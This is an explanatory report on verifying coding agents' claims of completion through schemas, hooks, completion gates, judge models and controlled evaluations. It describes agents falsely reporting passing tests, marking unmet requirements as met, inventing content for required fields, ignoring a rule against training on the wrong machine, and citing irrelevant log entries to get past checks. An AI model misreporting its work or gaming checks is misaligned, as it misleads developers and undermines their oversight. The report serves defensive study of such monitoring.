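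The objection therefore applies most strongly to rules that an agent reads once at the start, if at all. A completion template is more likely to work if the agent receives it at the end, because it prompts an extra step when the agent should take it. A developer can also see immediately if the agent has ignored the template. False entries are harder to spot, and adding more text cannot reliably prevent them.

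Some prohibitions also need more than written instructions. After the agent broke a written rule against training networks on the wrong computer, Safdar and Saadeldin added a script to prevent it.

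## What can a schema check in an agent's output, and what can it not?

When an agent fills in a form given as text, someone still has to notice the bad entries. A schema lets a program do part of that job. It describes in machine-readable form which fields an output must have and what kind of value each may hold, so a program can accept or reject the output. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format made of named fields. Here is a small one for the record that a coding agent might submit when it finishes:

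```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["claim", "evidence", "status"],
  "properties": {
    "claim": { "type": "string" },
    "evidence": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "status": { "enum": ["verified", "unverified"] }
  }
}
```

The record must contain a claim in words, a list of evidence, and one of two statuses. Each item of evidence should be the identifier of a tool call in the action log.

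### Two ways to enforce a schema

The first way is constrained decoding, which acts while the model writes. A model gives every possible next token a probability, then produces one token, and repeats this for each token in the text. The software running the model removes the tokens that would break the schema and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the model has reached the status field and gives "verified" a probability of 60%, "unverified" 10%, and the opening of an explanation, such as "I could not run the tests", 30%. If each is a single token, and the schema allows only the first two, the allowed total is 70%. Dividing by 0.7 raises "verified" to 86% and "unverified" to 14%. The output now has the right form, but the model can no longer give the explanation in that field.

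The second way is to let the model finish and then check the result. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) provides a schema for recording how researchers ran a benchmark, with a 90-line program that checks records against it. When a record fails, the program prints the reason, for example that a field must be an integer. A harness can send this kind of message back to an agent and ask it to try again. This method may take several attempts, but it works for any rule a program can check, including whether the output matches the action log.

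### One false claim, four levels of checking

Take the agent that read auth.ts, read the test file, edited auth.ts and stopped. The harness logged these actions as call-1, call-2 and call-3. The agent now submits the claim "All tests pass" with the status "verified". Whether a program catches the false claim depends on what the agent puts in the evidence field:

| Evidence field | Fault | Level that catches it |
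|---|---|---|
| Missing | The record lacks a required field | Form |
| An empty list | A "verified" claim needs at least one piece of evidence | Consistency |
| call-9 | The log contains no call-9 | Reference |
| call-2 | This call read the test file but ran nothing | Meaning |

The schema above covers only form. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, can also express the consistency rule by requiring a non-empty evidence list whenever the status is "verified". The reference check needs the log, so a separate program has to look up the identifier. Or the harness could generate a new schema at the end of each session that permits only identifiers from that session's log. Constrained decoding would then prevent the agent from citing call-9, though the agent could still cite call-2.

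A program can also do some of the checking for meaning. It can test whether the cited call ran the project's test command after the last edit, and whether the command reported success. These checks would reject call-2, as well as a test run from before the edit. They work because "All tests pass" is a narrow claim and the developer can name the right command in advance. "The login bug is fixed" is harder to check, because every test might pass without running the faulty code. A person or a model judge has to decide whether the evidence bears on that claim.

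A record with the status "unverified" and no evidence passes every level, as it should, because the agent has marked the claim as unchecked. But an agent that deleted a folder and submitted no claim about it would pass too. To catch omissions, a program has to go through the log and require a claim for every deletion.

### The right type is not the truth

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's records include the model's temperature, a number that controls how random its output is and is usually set between 0 and 2. They report that a temperature of 999 passes their validator because 999 is a number. They considered adding plausibility checks but decided that readers should judge what is invalid and what is merely odd. A maximum of 2 would catch this entry, but it would not catch a record that lists 0.7 for a run that used 0.

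An empty answer can also have the right type. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) tested a schema for records of decisions, such as accepting a disputed label in a dataset. Brandes made 164 faulty copies of three records, each with one defect. The schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required property and none of the other 113, which had blank fields, missing details or internal contradictions. Those proportions follow from how Brandes designed the schema and the defects, so they are not detection rates for real records. A more worrying result is that the schema accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty.

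Brandes then added programs that look for blank fields and contradictions. The programs still accepted a record that presented a split vote as unanimous. The record was correctly formatted and internally consistent, so only a log kept by someone else could have exposed the false claim.

The same sort of entries appear in real forms. Brandes examined 25 public statements in which online platforms explained why they had restricted something. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another, the platform admitted that it had copied in a date so that it could upload the statement.

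### Agent Gym and skipped steps

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a system from Google Cloud that checks an existing agent's work without changing the agent. Their published version handles invoices. The agent works through nine stages and leaves a file after each, and the system then checks the case in three layers:

1. An ordinary program checks that the agent took each value from the right source, and looks for required validation steps that the agent skipped.
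2. A language model reads the company's rule book and sorts the rules into groups. The system reuses this result until the rule book changes.
3. A language model compares the case with each group of rules. If it finds a possible violation, it repeats the check twice, and the system reports the violation only if all three checks agree.

The search for skipped steps is the most promising part for coding agents, because it doesn't depend on what the agent says. An equivalent check would look for a test run after the last edit, regardless of what the agent claims in its final message. The program would need to know which steps each case requires, since even the invoice agent may correctly skip later stages once it has rejected an invoice.

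The third layer accepts more missed violations in return for fewer false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 10% of compliant cases and catches 80% of violations. If the three checks were independent, requiring all of them to agree would cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 51%. Repeated checks by the same model probably make similar mistakes, so both rates would fall by less. The system also treats ambiguous cases as compliant. Omran and colleagues do not report how many violations it catches or misses.

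### Tying each claim to a tool result

Several recent systems produce reports that link claims to evidence. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), research agents submit their final reports to a program that checks that fields are filled and figure files exist. It also compares each cited output with a digital fingerprint recorded earlier and checks that reported numbers appear in the cited results. The program returns rejected reports to the agent with the reasons.

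A number can appear in a tool's output without supporting the sentence that cites it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent systems, separates the sources an agent cites from the sources that support its claim. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies a similar distinction to coding. In its example, an agent claims that a repaired loop processes every item exactly once. At step 14, the agent ran the function and got the expected result, which supports the claim. At steps 20 to 25, it gave up on running the project's test suite because a required package would not install, which leaves the claim partly unverified. A single "verified" status would hide the abandoned tests. But a language model assigns these labels, and the judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study agreed with a human coder on only 56% of claims.

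*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) uses programs to check the facts they can determine: whether the agent called a tool, what order events happened in, what a stored value is now, and whether a file exists.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, measured how many false claims such checks can catch. For each tool call, the harness creates a signed receipt with details such as the number of results. The model cannot forge a receipt because it does not have the signing key. In its answer, the model labels each claim with a receipt and marks it as a direct result or an inference. If the receipt records three emails but the model reports five, a program flags the answer.

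Basu inserted errors into 1,200 simulated answers and left 600 correct. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts, and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which doesn't match the 87% average across the six equally common kinds of error. Basu also chose kinds of error that receipts are well suited to expose. In a real report, a misleading paraphrase of a genuine result could easily go undetected.

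*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) went further by training a model to write evidence records as it answered. For each sentence, the model records a tool call, the part of the result it used, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that part. The checks resemble the levels in the auth.ts example: the record must have the right format, the tool call must exist, and the source must be genuine and support the sentence.

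They tested the model on 2,550 questions about images:

| Training | Correct answers | Tool calls | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use only | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Tool use with evidence records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 77.5% |
| Further training with rewards for sound evidence | 78.2% | 3,486 | 93.6% |

Traceability is Yu and colleagues' measure of how well the records match the evidence. The first two rows give a better estimate of what the records contributed, because the third model also had more training. In that final stage, an answer earned no reward if any of its evidence records failed a check. Without this rule, accuracy was 74.6%, but traceability was still 91.7%, so most of the rise in traceability came from other parts of the training. Yu and colleagues caution that a sound record does not prove the model used the evidence it cites.

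### Do strict formats make models reason worse?

Requiring a format can lower a model's accuracy, by an amount that depends on the model and on whether it has to reason inside the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on problems in mathematics, science and logic. When the prompt asked for a format such as JSON, the models' average accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points compared with free prose. When software also enforced the format, which is called constrained decoding, the total drop was 2.3 to 8.7 points, so most of the loss came from the request.

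Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the open-weight models' loss by letting each model answer freely before putting its answer into the required format.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcing a schema does no harm in itself when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In their proof, as in the status example, the software divides the probability of each allowed token by a total that is at most 1, so the probability of an allowed answer cannot fall. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the model has already done the same reasoning with or without enforcement.

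In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models answered a word puzzle from fixed reasoning, and enforcement raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Some of this gain may have come from answers being easier to extract, because the researchers counted a correct answer as wrong if their program could not extract it.

The results are compatible because the proof does not cover reasoning and formatting at the same time, which is when Lee and colleagues' models lost accuracy. A coding agent normally fills in a completion record after doing the work, so the record should do little harm to the code, although neither study tested coding agents.

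### Does a required field prompt invention?

A schema can easily exclude the correct answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked 13 models how people had reacted to a social media post that showed 12,400 likes but none of the replies. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When a schema required it to choose a sentiment, list themes and give a quotation, it did so in all 40 trials. When every field also allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", it never did.

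Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction in 100% of trials when the schema had required fields. But eight of those ten had already done so in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the required fields added little for them. Letting models answer that the evidence was insufficient also helped weaker models less. All nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials when they had that option.

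In all 40 trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the format to explain why it could not honestly fill in the required fields. A harness that checked only the format would have rejected all of these answers.

Fields with a fixed list of values seem to carry the most risk. In a second test, Usman used untranscribed support calls. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood, which it had to pick from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field.

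Minimum list lengths cause a similar problem. *Padding to k* (2026) found that open-weight models pad their lists when a schema sets a minimum number of entries. A rule requiring an agent to name three untested risks might therefore produce one real risk and two fillers.

Some prompts even tell models to make up an entry. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, instructs models to use the first permitted value if they can't find a required one and the schema has no default. An agent that followed this rule with the completion record above would write "verified". The rule would be safer if the schema listed "unverified" first.

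The models in these experiments could not obtain the missing replies or transcripts, but a coding agent can often run a missing test. A required evidence field might therefore prompt the agent to do the work. This happened in Ma and colleagues' illustration of Zoro, where a blocked agent wrote and tested the script it had left out.

### How many retries does a strict format need?

No published study appears to count how many retries coding agents need to produce completion records. The closest figures come from Basu's study, in which Claude added the required labels about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. The other 8% to 15% of responses would have needed at least one retry, but Basu treated them as unsupported instead of sending them back.

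Constrained decoding avoids most retries caused by malformed output, but not those caused by a test run missing from the log. A harness needs to limit retries for missing evidence, because the agent may be unable to supply it. Agent Gym sets a limit for a related task, in which a language model proposes a new correction rule. The model gets up to three attempts to stop the rule from affecting the wrong cases. If they all fail, an expert sees the rule with a warning.

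Retries can also teach an agent to pass the check without doing the work. If the harness returns an error because call-9 does not exist, the agent may run the tests, or it may instead cite call-2, which does exist.

### Effects on particular biases

None of these studies measures whether a schema makes a coding agent less overconfident or less likely to make unverified claims or drift back to its plan. Basu counted how many planted errors a program caught, which does not show whether agents made fewer errors. Yu and colleagues found that evidence records improved, but in a model specially trained to write them.

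Checks are likely to work better against some biases than others. Checks on reference and meaning directly address unverified claims. Overconfidence is much harder to catch, because a schema can require an agent to give its chance of success as a number between 0 and 1 but cannot make that number accurate.

To limit narrative drift, it may be better for a coding harness to fill in the list of actions from its own log and leave the agent to explain them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi do something similar for benchmark records, supplying patches of about 30 lines that make two existing harnesses write the record themselves at the end of a run.

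## What do interceptors and completion gates change, and what do they cost?

A schema check only produces a result, which has no effect unless an interceptor acts on it. An interceptor is a program that sits between the agent and its tools or its user and can stop an action or send a message back. A completion gate is an interceptor that accepts "done" from the agent only after a check.

### Where an interceptor can sit

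*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) distinguishes three positions for an interceptor: inside the harness, on the protocol the harness uses to call its tools, and on the network connection to the model's provider.

| Position | What it sees | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Each tool call in structured form, the agent that made it, and the harness's own state | The harness has to offer a place to attach it, and each harness needs its own adapter |
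| On the tool protocol | Tool calls and results as structured messages | It misses anything that never becomes a tool call |
| On the connection to the model | Requests to the model and its responses | It has to reconstruct tool calls from network data, and cannot tell which of several agents made them |

An interceptor's position matters particularly for completion claims. The agent's final message contains no tool call, so an interceptor on the tool protocol receives the claim only if the harness makes the agent report completion through a tool. A program inside the harness can read the final message directly and compare it with the action log.

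What an interceptor can prevent also depends on when it acts. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish pre-action denial, which stops an action from running, from post-action denial, which lets it run and withholds the result. Post-action denial comes too late if the action deletes a folder. But a gate can still catch a false claim such as "All tests pass" after the agent has written it, because the harm comes when the developer relies on it.

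An interceptor also needs a rule for what to do when its own check breaks. If the test command crashes before running any tests, a fail-closed gate refuses the claim and a fail-open gate lets it through. Bhardwaj and colleagues record such a case as "unevaluated", because counting it as a pass or a failure would distort the agent's compliance rate. An earlier version of their software had this kind of silent error. It laid out the same data differently for the code that enforced rules and the code that measured compliance. A rule about private data worked in one and always came out false in the other, so it had two compliance rates.

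### A hook that runs the tests

Developers usually attach an interceptor to a coding harness through hooks. Carter, in *Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist*, describes two kinds of hook in Claude Code. A PreToolUse hook can block a tool call before it runs, and a Stop hook can block delivery of the agent's response when the agent tries to finish.

Take the agent that edits auth.ts and, without running the tests, writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." With a Stop hook in place, the session would continue like this:

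1. The harness runs the hook instead of ending the session.
2. The hook runs the project's test command, and one of the three tests fails.
3. The hook refuses the message and returns the test output to the agent.
4. The agent reads the failure, corrects its edit and again says that it has finished.
5. The hook runs the tests again. All three pass, and the developer receives the message.

The hook runs the tests without assessing the agent's message, so confident wording can't influence the result. The agent's first report was still false, and nothing in this process makes the agent less likely to write another false report. But a passing test run now supports the claim that reaches the developer.

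*IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a hook of this kind in a set of extensions for several coding agents. The hook stops the agent from finishing while the code fails its tests or two lighter automatic checks. If it finds no tools to run these checks, it lets the agent finish. Each attempt to finish requires one run of the checks plus any repairs, so a test suite that takes 20 minutes adds at least 20 minutes to the session.

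A gate can also trap an agent that doesn't know how to fix the failure. Moreira's software counts consecutive failing test runs. Once the count passes a small threshold, it blocks the next run until the agent records a diagnosis of the cause. Moreira chose this threshold without deriving it from data.

### Why a gate should lie outside the model

IACDM is a method for building software with AI in eight phases, each ending at a gate. Moreira argues that a model without tools cannot determine whether its output is correct, because it produces plausible text and has nothing to check that text against. Asking it to approve its own work only produces more such text, and models tend to agree with what they see. In human teams, gates are often conventions that people can waive when they are in a hurry. Moreira therefore has a separate program decide whether to grant the agent's request to move to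 the next phase.

How well that arrangement works depends on what the program inspects. In early versions, the agent marked each requirement as met, and the program checked the marks. One phase required a table of criticisms of the design, and agents marked that requirement as met every time, though the table was almost always missing. Moreira then changed some requirements so that the program checks that a file exists and isn't empty. For tests, the program now accepts only a passing run that another program has observed.

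A version for GitHub Copilot kept the same phases, requirements and prompts, but Copilot had no hooks at the time, so by Moreira's estimate most of the enforcement could not run. The model announced that it had met the requirements, and nothing could check this claim. Moreira withdrew the version in May 2026. A version for models that run on the developer's own computer also lacked hooks but kept the program that controls the phases, and Moreira did not withdraw it. Moreira calls the Copilot case a single uncontrolled observation, and there are no error counts to compare the versions with and without enforcement.

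Even an external gate can fail. In a later trial of 12 projects, the program that was supposed to observe test runs missed passing runs in four of them, so the gate refused finished work. In one case the program did not recognise the word order of the test output, and in another a setting had suppressed the summary it was looking for. All four agents got past the gate by giving the program the output of a real test run, and all four disclosed this, but the program would also have accepted invented output. The formal records of those projects listed the tests as passed and omitted the program's failure to detect them.

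Moreira concludes that preventing forgery without preventing false refusals "produces stuck agents rather than honest ones". One improvement would be to use a test command's exit code, the number that indicates success or failure, instead of interpreting its printed output.

### Verify-gated completion

In *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) apply the same principle to a system of specialised agents. The agent that does the work cannot close the task. It submits a claim and an evidence record, which must list missing evidence as well as what the agent found. A verifier decides whether to admit the claim.

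The verifier admits a claim only if eleven conditions all hold. For example:

- the claim describes the work as done, not partly done;
- the evidence reaches a required standard;
- the record names who is responsible;
- the facts about the task are up to date;
- no earlier objection remains open.

The gate refuses a claim if any item is missing or unclear. If the problem looks fixable, the verifier marks the claim as blocked, and the system opens a recovery record that names an owner and a next step. The repaired work has to go through the gate again.

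The verifier is read-only, so it can inspect the work but not change it. If it found a fault in the auth.ts patch, corrected it and then approved the result, the log would no longer separate the check from the repair, and the repair would have had no independent check.

This architecture case study does not test whether the gate improves anything. Of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome, 1,791 (99.5%) ended in success, but almost all of them came from tests, drills and other activity outside production. Only 17 came from production, and the gate admitted nine of those claims and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for each block, so readers can't tell which blocks were justified. Nguyen and Tran did not run the system without the gate for comparison or measure how much time and how many tokens the gate used. They claim only that the design leaves a record people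 can inspect.

### Checking obligations throughout the work

SpecHarness, the system that Li and colleagues propose, has a proper evaluation. It starts checking before the agent says that it has finished.

Before the agent starts work, SpecHarness uses a language model to extract requirements from the task, the workspace and any instructions the agent will see. It turns a requirement into a hard obligation only if the requirement is mandatory, the text supplies the necessary details, and a program can check it reliably. Each checking program must first give the right answers on prepared cases, including deliberate violations and missing files. All other requirements remain advice. The 509 requirements in the 87 SkillsBench tasks yielded 250 hard obligations, though several requirements can contribute to one obligation.

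While the agent works, SpecHarness enforces 44% of these obligations by controlling every known way the agent could take the relevant action, so it can block the action beforehand. It enforces the other 56% by checking the effect afterwards. It writes each result to a ledger that the agent can't edit.

One task asks for a web page that draws charts with a local copy of a software library. After the agent writes the page, a program confirms that the files exist and that the page loads the local copy. The ledger records a pass for that version of the files. If the agent then edits the page, the pass becomes stale and the new version has to pass before the agent can finish, because SpecHarness accepts completion only when every mandatory obligation has a current pass.

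Li and colleagues compared it with adapted versions of three other systems, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent. Agentic Rubrics assesses the output after the work is done, VeriMAP checks the claim of completion, and AgentSpec blocks actions that break rules.

| System | Tasks that passed the hidden tests | Tasks accepted as complete that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 74.7% | 23.0% |
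| VeriMAP | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| AgentSpec | 78.2% | 24.1% (cannot be right) |
| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% |

Judging by the percentages, the agent alone failed 25 of the 87 tasks and claimed to have completed all 25. With SpecHarness, it failed 13, and the system accepted six of those as complete. So false completions fell by 19, because the agent solved 12 more tasks and the system rejected seven of its failures.

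Across seven models, the average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. On the easier GuideBench, it rose from 86.2% to 91.3%. On SkillsBench, SpecHarness used 1.53 times as many tokens as the agent alone and took 1.24 times as long, not counting the work of preparing the obligations.

A gate can also refuse good work. The agent alone passed 62 tasks, and SpecHarness preserved 60 or 61 of those passes, depending on which of the paper's figures is right. When Li and colleagues let checking programs block work without first showing that the programs were reliable, false completions fell slightly further, to 5.7%, but the overall pass rate dropped to 79.3% and only 90.3% of the original passes were preserved.

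These gains do not show what the gate contributes on its own. SpecHarness also gave agents specific feedback and extra tokens to repair their work, which the baseline agent did not have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the whole system. A fairer baseline would give the agent the same budget and feedback but accept its claim that it had finished.

Two of the figures are also impossible by the paper's own definitions. AgentSpec failed 21.8% of the tasks, so it cannot have wrongly accepted 24.1%. The paper also reports that SpecHarness without its ledger wrongly accepted 25.3% of tasks but failed only 18.4%. The second error matters more, because the comparison between SpecHarness with and without the ledger is the main evidence that the ledger itself reduces false completions.

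### Advice or a block?

An interceptor can also pass its verdict to the agent as advice. Tranchenko tried both approaches in a Claude Code plugin in October 2026 (*Accurate and Useless*, 2026). This is a practitioner's account, and Tranchenko may have a commercial interest in the plugin, which he helps develop. Jev, a fast and cheap judge model, answered 4,222 small questions from the plugin across five software builds.

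At first, the plugin added Jev's answers to the agents' briefing documents, but agents rarely acted on the answers. In the four builds with usable records, agents followed 0, 2, 39 and 10 of them. Tranchenko also let agents consult Jev whenever they were unsure, but in the main build they did so in only about 8% of the runs where they could.

In the main build, Jev judged the relevance of files with 95.6% accuracy, but about 96% of the files were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would have done at least as well. Jev's AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance. In 24 checks, an agent later read or edited the file, and Jev had judged it irrelevant in 21 of them. The agents may have ignored the advice because nothing obliged them to follow it, or because they noticed its errors, and Tranchenko can't tell which from his data. For files, he thinks the second explanation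 is likely, since the agents found the ones that Jev had dismissed.

He then made Jev's answer binding. Before a reviewing agent could raise a serious complaint about code, it had to query Jev on whether the code supported it. This version produced only three answers in live use before he removed Jev, so he tested it on complaints from earlier builds. Jev would have challenged 82% of the genuine complaints and endorsed none. It reliably separated out complaints that had nothing to do with the code (AUROC 0.97), but it could hardly distinguish defective code from the repaired version (0.62).

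A plainer question raised the second figure to 0.77, but any threshold still challenged too many genuine complaints for the number of outdated ones it caught. A threshold that caught 44% of the outdated complaints also challenged 11% of the genuine ones, and one that caught 80% challenged 44%.

Blocking therefore makes a checker's mistakes more harmful. If Jev had been able to block agents, they would have had to stop for bad verdicts that they could ignore as advice. A checker of unknown quality can instead run silently while someone compares its verdicts with what happens later.

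A stronger judge's verdicts might be worth acting on. On 30 pairs of defective and repaired code, Claude Opus reached an AUROC of at least 0.97. But a strong judge costs more, and if it is the same model as the agent, it may miss the same errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues had two copies of one Mistral model handle 6,000 simulated retail and finance tasks. At least one copy broke a rule on 2,418 tasks, and both did on 2,177 of those, or 90%. When a different model replaced the second copy, the overlap fell to between 74% and 79%.

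In these tasks, the second copy took over from the first, so it may have inherited some failures, but the effect also appeared when the copies worked separately. Neither copy was reviewing the other's work, so the 90% figure does not measure how often a reviewer would miss errors. The result is still a reason to prefer tests to a model's approval or, if tests aren't available, to use a different model as the judge.

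### How many alarms would be right?

When the error is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1.8% of sessions contain severe overselling, as Transluce found in SWE-chat. Among 10,000 sessions, that makes 180 severe cases and 9,820 others. A detector with 90% sensitivity catches 162 of the 180. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the others, it raises 491 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is:

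162 / (162 + 491) = 25%

The table varies the assumptions while keeping sensitivity at 90%. The lower rate of overselling, 0.1%, is the one from Transluce's own sessions.

| Sessions with severe overselling | Other sessions wrongly flagged | Alarms per 10,000 sessions | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 5% | 653 | 25% |
| 1.8% | 1% | 260 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 509 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 109 | 8% |

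Better sensitivity would hardly help. If a detector caught all 180 severe cases but still flagged 5% of the other sessions, 27% of its alarms would be correct. More frequent checks would cause more false alarms. A hook that inspected every action and wrongly blocked one harmless action in a thousand would interrupt about 6% of 59-action sessions, assuming independent errors.

Whether 25% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. Three unnecessary test runs for every real catch may be worthwhile, but a developer who is interrupted unnecessarily that often may start dismissing the alarms.

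Real checkers can do far worse than 25%. Nguyen and Tran ran a second, rule-based checker in the background, without letting it block anything. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as unsafe to accept, and they count only two of those alarms as correct. Some of the others may be unconfirmed rather than false, because 496 of the samples had no comparable final outcome. The checker cleared the remaining 1,526 samples without a recorded mistake. Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory.

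Carter reports something similar from nine months of running a business on Claude Code, with up to 12 sessions at once and 148 hooks. When he audited his guards against their logs, he found about 8,000 firings that had not caught a single real problem, and he removed the guards responsible. At 25% precision, about 2,000 of those firings would have caught real problems.

Carter reports the figure himself, in a single line. It seems to cover only the guards he removed, so it does not show that the other hooks were useless. The removed guards may have flagged harmless actions, or they may have checked for a mistake the agent no longer made. Carter mainly concludes that instructions decay and enforcement doesn't, but his audit suggests that guards also need checking over time.

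### What still gets through

A gate that runs tests misses whatever the tests miss. In one of Moreira's projects, an agent added a safety check that could never have any effect, because its condition was always true for the sizes the agent had chosen. All 62 tests still passed. Mutation testing, which involves deliberately breaking the code to see whether the tests fail, revealed the problem. Disabling the safety check broke only two tests, while another deliberate fault broke 14. Moreira's other examples include tests that never reach the situation the requirement is about, and fixes that close one path to a defect but let it return by another. An agent that can edit the tests can also weaken them, unless the gate runs a protected copy.

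A gate also enforces its specification when that specification is wrong or incomplete. Under SpecHarness, 164 of 609 runs across the seven models still failed the hidden tests, and the published rates imply that the system accepted 78 of those as complete. Li and colleagues attribute 35 of the failures to requirements that the system could not enforce and 28 to differences between its checks and the hidden tests.

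Completion gates miss some requirements because nobody turns them into checks. Moreira found four cases in which finished software broke a commitment made during its design. One program was supposed to process its data piece by piece, but its memory use grew in proportion to the input size. All four problems were found by accident. Such a commitment needs a test that would fail if the software broke it.

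A program can't test every claim. It can confirm that a web page loads the right library, but not that visitors will find the page clear. SpecHarness treats requirements like clarity as advice, and Moreira leaves them to a person, with four of the eight gates requiring human judgement. A gate that checks only the code also won't catch errors in the agent's account of how it produced the code. If the tests pass, a Stop hook will let the agent's final message through even if it describes a plan the agent abandoned.

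## How can one tell whether a correction has worked?

Suppose a coding agent keeps calling untested work finished. After a bad week, the developer adds a rule against this to CLAUDE.md, and the complaints stop. The rule may have worked, but the complaints might have stopped without it.

### Why fewer complaints prove little

People tend to add rules after an unusually bad week, and the next week is usually better anyway because of regression to the mean. Suppose a team runs 50 sessions a week and the agent falsely claims completion in 20% of them. That makes ten false claims in an average week, but by chance alone the worst week in ten will have about 14. If the team adds a rule after that week, it can expect the number to fall back to ten, a drop of more than a quarter, even if the rule does nothing.

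Failures may also stop because the model has changed. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated past failures with a newer model, three of them did not occur even without the fix, though someone reading only his ledger might have credited the fixes. Easier tasks may also reduce failures. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents made far fewer false claims of completion on the easier benchmark, so a team that moves from a difficult feature to routine maintenance may see fewer such claims regardless of its rules.

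An agent can also stop using a phrase without changing its behaviour. If the developer bans "this should work now", the agent may write "the fix is complete" without testing any more than before. Complaints can also fall because the developer trusts the new rule and reads the agent's reports less carefully.

Some rules make matters worse. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, gave small language models one-line tasks such as "Ship the Sam draft now". There was only one draft for Sam, but the models often asked which draft the user meant. The researchers told one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, not to ask unnecessary questions. In three sets of 200 tasks, the number of times a supervising program stepped in rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

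### A sound test

To find out whether a Stop hook that runs a project's tests reduces false claims of completion, for example, a team could collect a few hundred past tasks and run each one twice from a fresh copy of the code, once with the hook and once without. The model, its settings and its other instructions should be the same both times.

A team that can't repeat its work can turn the hook on or off at random at the start of each session. If developers choose for themselves, they may turn it on for the tasks that worry them most, which would make the hook look worse than it is. A session should be counted in its original group even if the hook crashes or the developer turns it off, because both will also happen in ordinary use.

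The success of a correction has to be measured by something other than the agent's words. An evaluation could count a false completion whenever the agent says the work is done but the work fails tests the agent has never seen. The hook's own tests would not work for this, because any message that gets past the hook has already passed them.

The team also has to measure the harm a correction does, since an agent could avoid false claims of completion by never saying "done". Zavattari and colleagues saw a similar failure when they retrained some layers of another small model, gemma-2-2b, to stop it asking needless questions. It asked no questions about 100 clear requests, but also none about 100 ambiguous ones, where it should have asked. For the hook, the team should count how many tasks the agent completes correctly, how often the hook blocks correct work, and how much extra time and how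 many extra tokens it uses. The team should repeat these measurements later, since Carter found in an audit that some guards had fired thousands of times without catching anything.

Errors in the test software can make a correction look more effective than it is. When Zavattari and colleagues tested a model called OLMo-3, their program did not stop at the end of the model's turn, so it attached a stray word to the model's replies and misread them. This made the uncorrected model look worse than it was, which exaggerated the benefit of every correction. The researchers noticed the error because the uncorrected model's results did not match its earlier behaviour. A team can make the same check by comparing its sessions without the hook with its older sessions before it looks at the hook's effect.

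Finally, the team should write down what will count as success before it sees any results. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a rule to predict which models would benefit from retraining only selected layers. The rule failed on the next model they tried, and its replacement failed on a later one. They reported both failures and did not propose a third rule, although they could easily have found one that fitted the five models they had tested by then. They kept the predictions in their own notes, so readers cannot verify that the predictions came before the results.

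### How many sessions does it take?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If p₁ is the error rate without the countermeasure and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly this many sessions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the calculation is:

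n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

The first and last rows of the table use Transluce's SWE-chat rates for any overselling and for severe cases.

| Rate without | Rate with | Sessions in each group | Errors to expect, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.7% | 17.4% | About 100 | 35 and 17 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 | 40 and 20 |
| 20% | 15% | About 900 | 180 and 135 |
| 1.8% | 0.9% | About 2,600 | 47 and 23 |

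It takes 13 times as many sessions to detect a halving of the rare error as of the one at 20%, because the test's power depends mainly on how many errors turn up. Smaller improvements also take many sessions to detect (third row).

The formula assumes that sessions are independent. Running the same tasks in both groups can reduce the number of sessions needed, since hard tasks then affect both groups equally. Sessions that resemble one another increase the number needed, because five attempts at the same bug provide less information than attempts at five different tasks.

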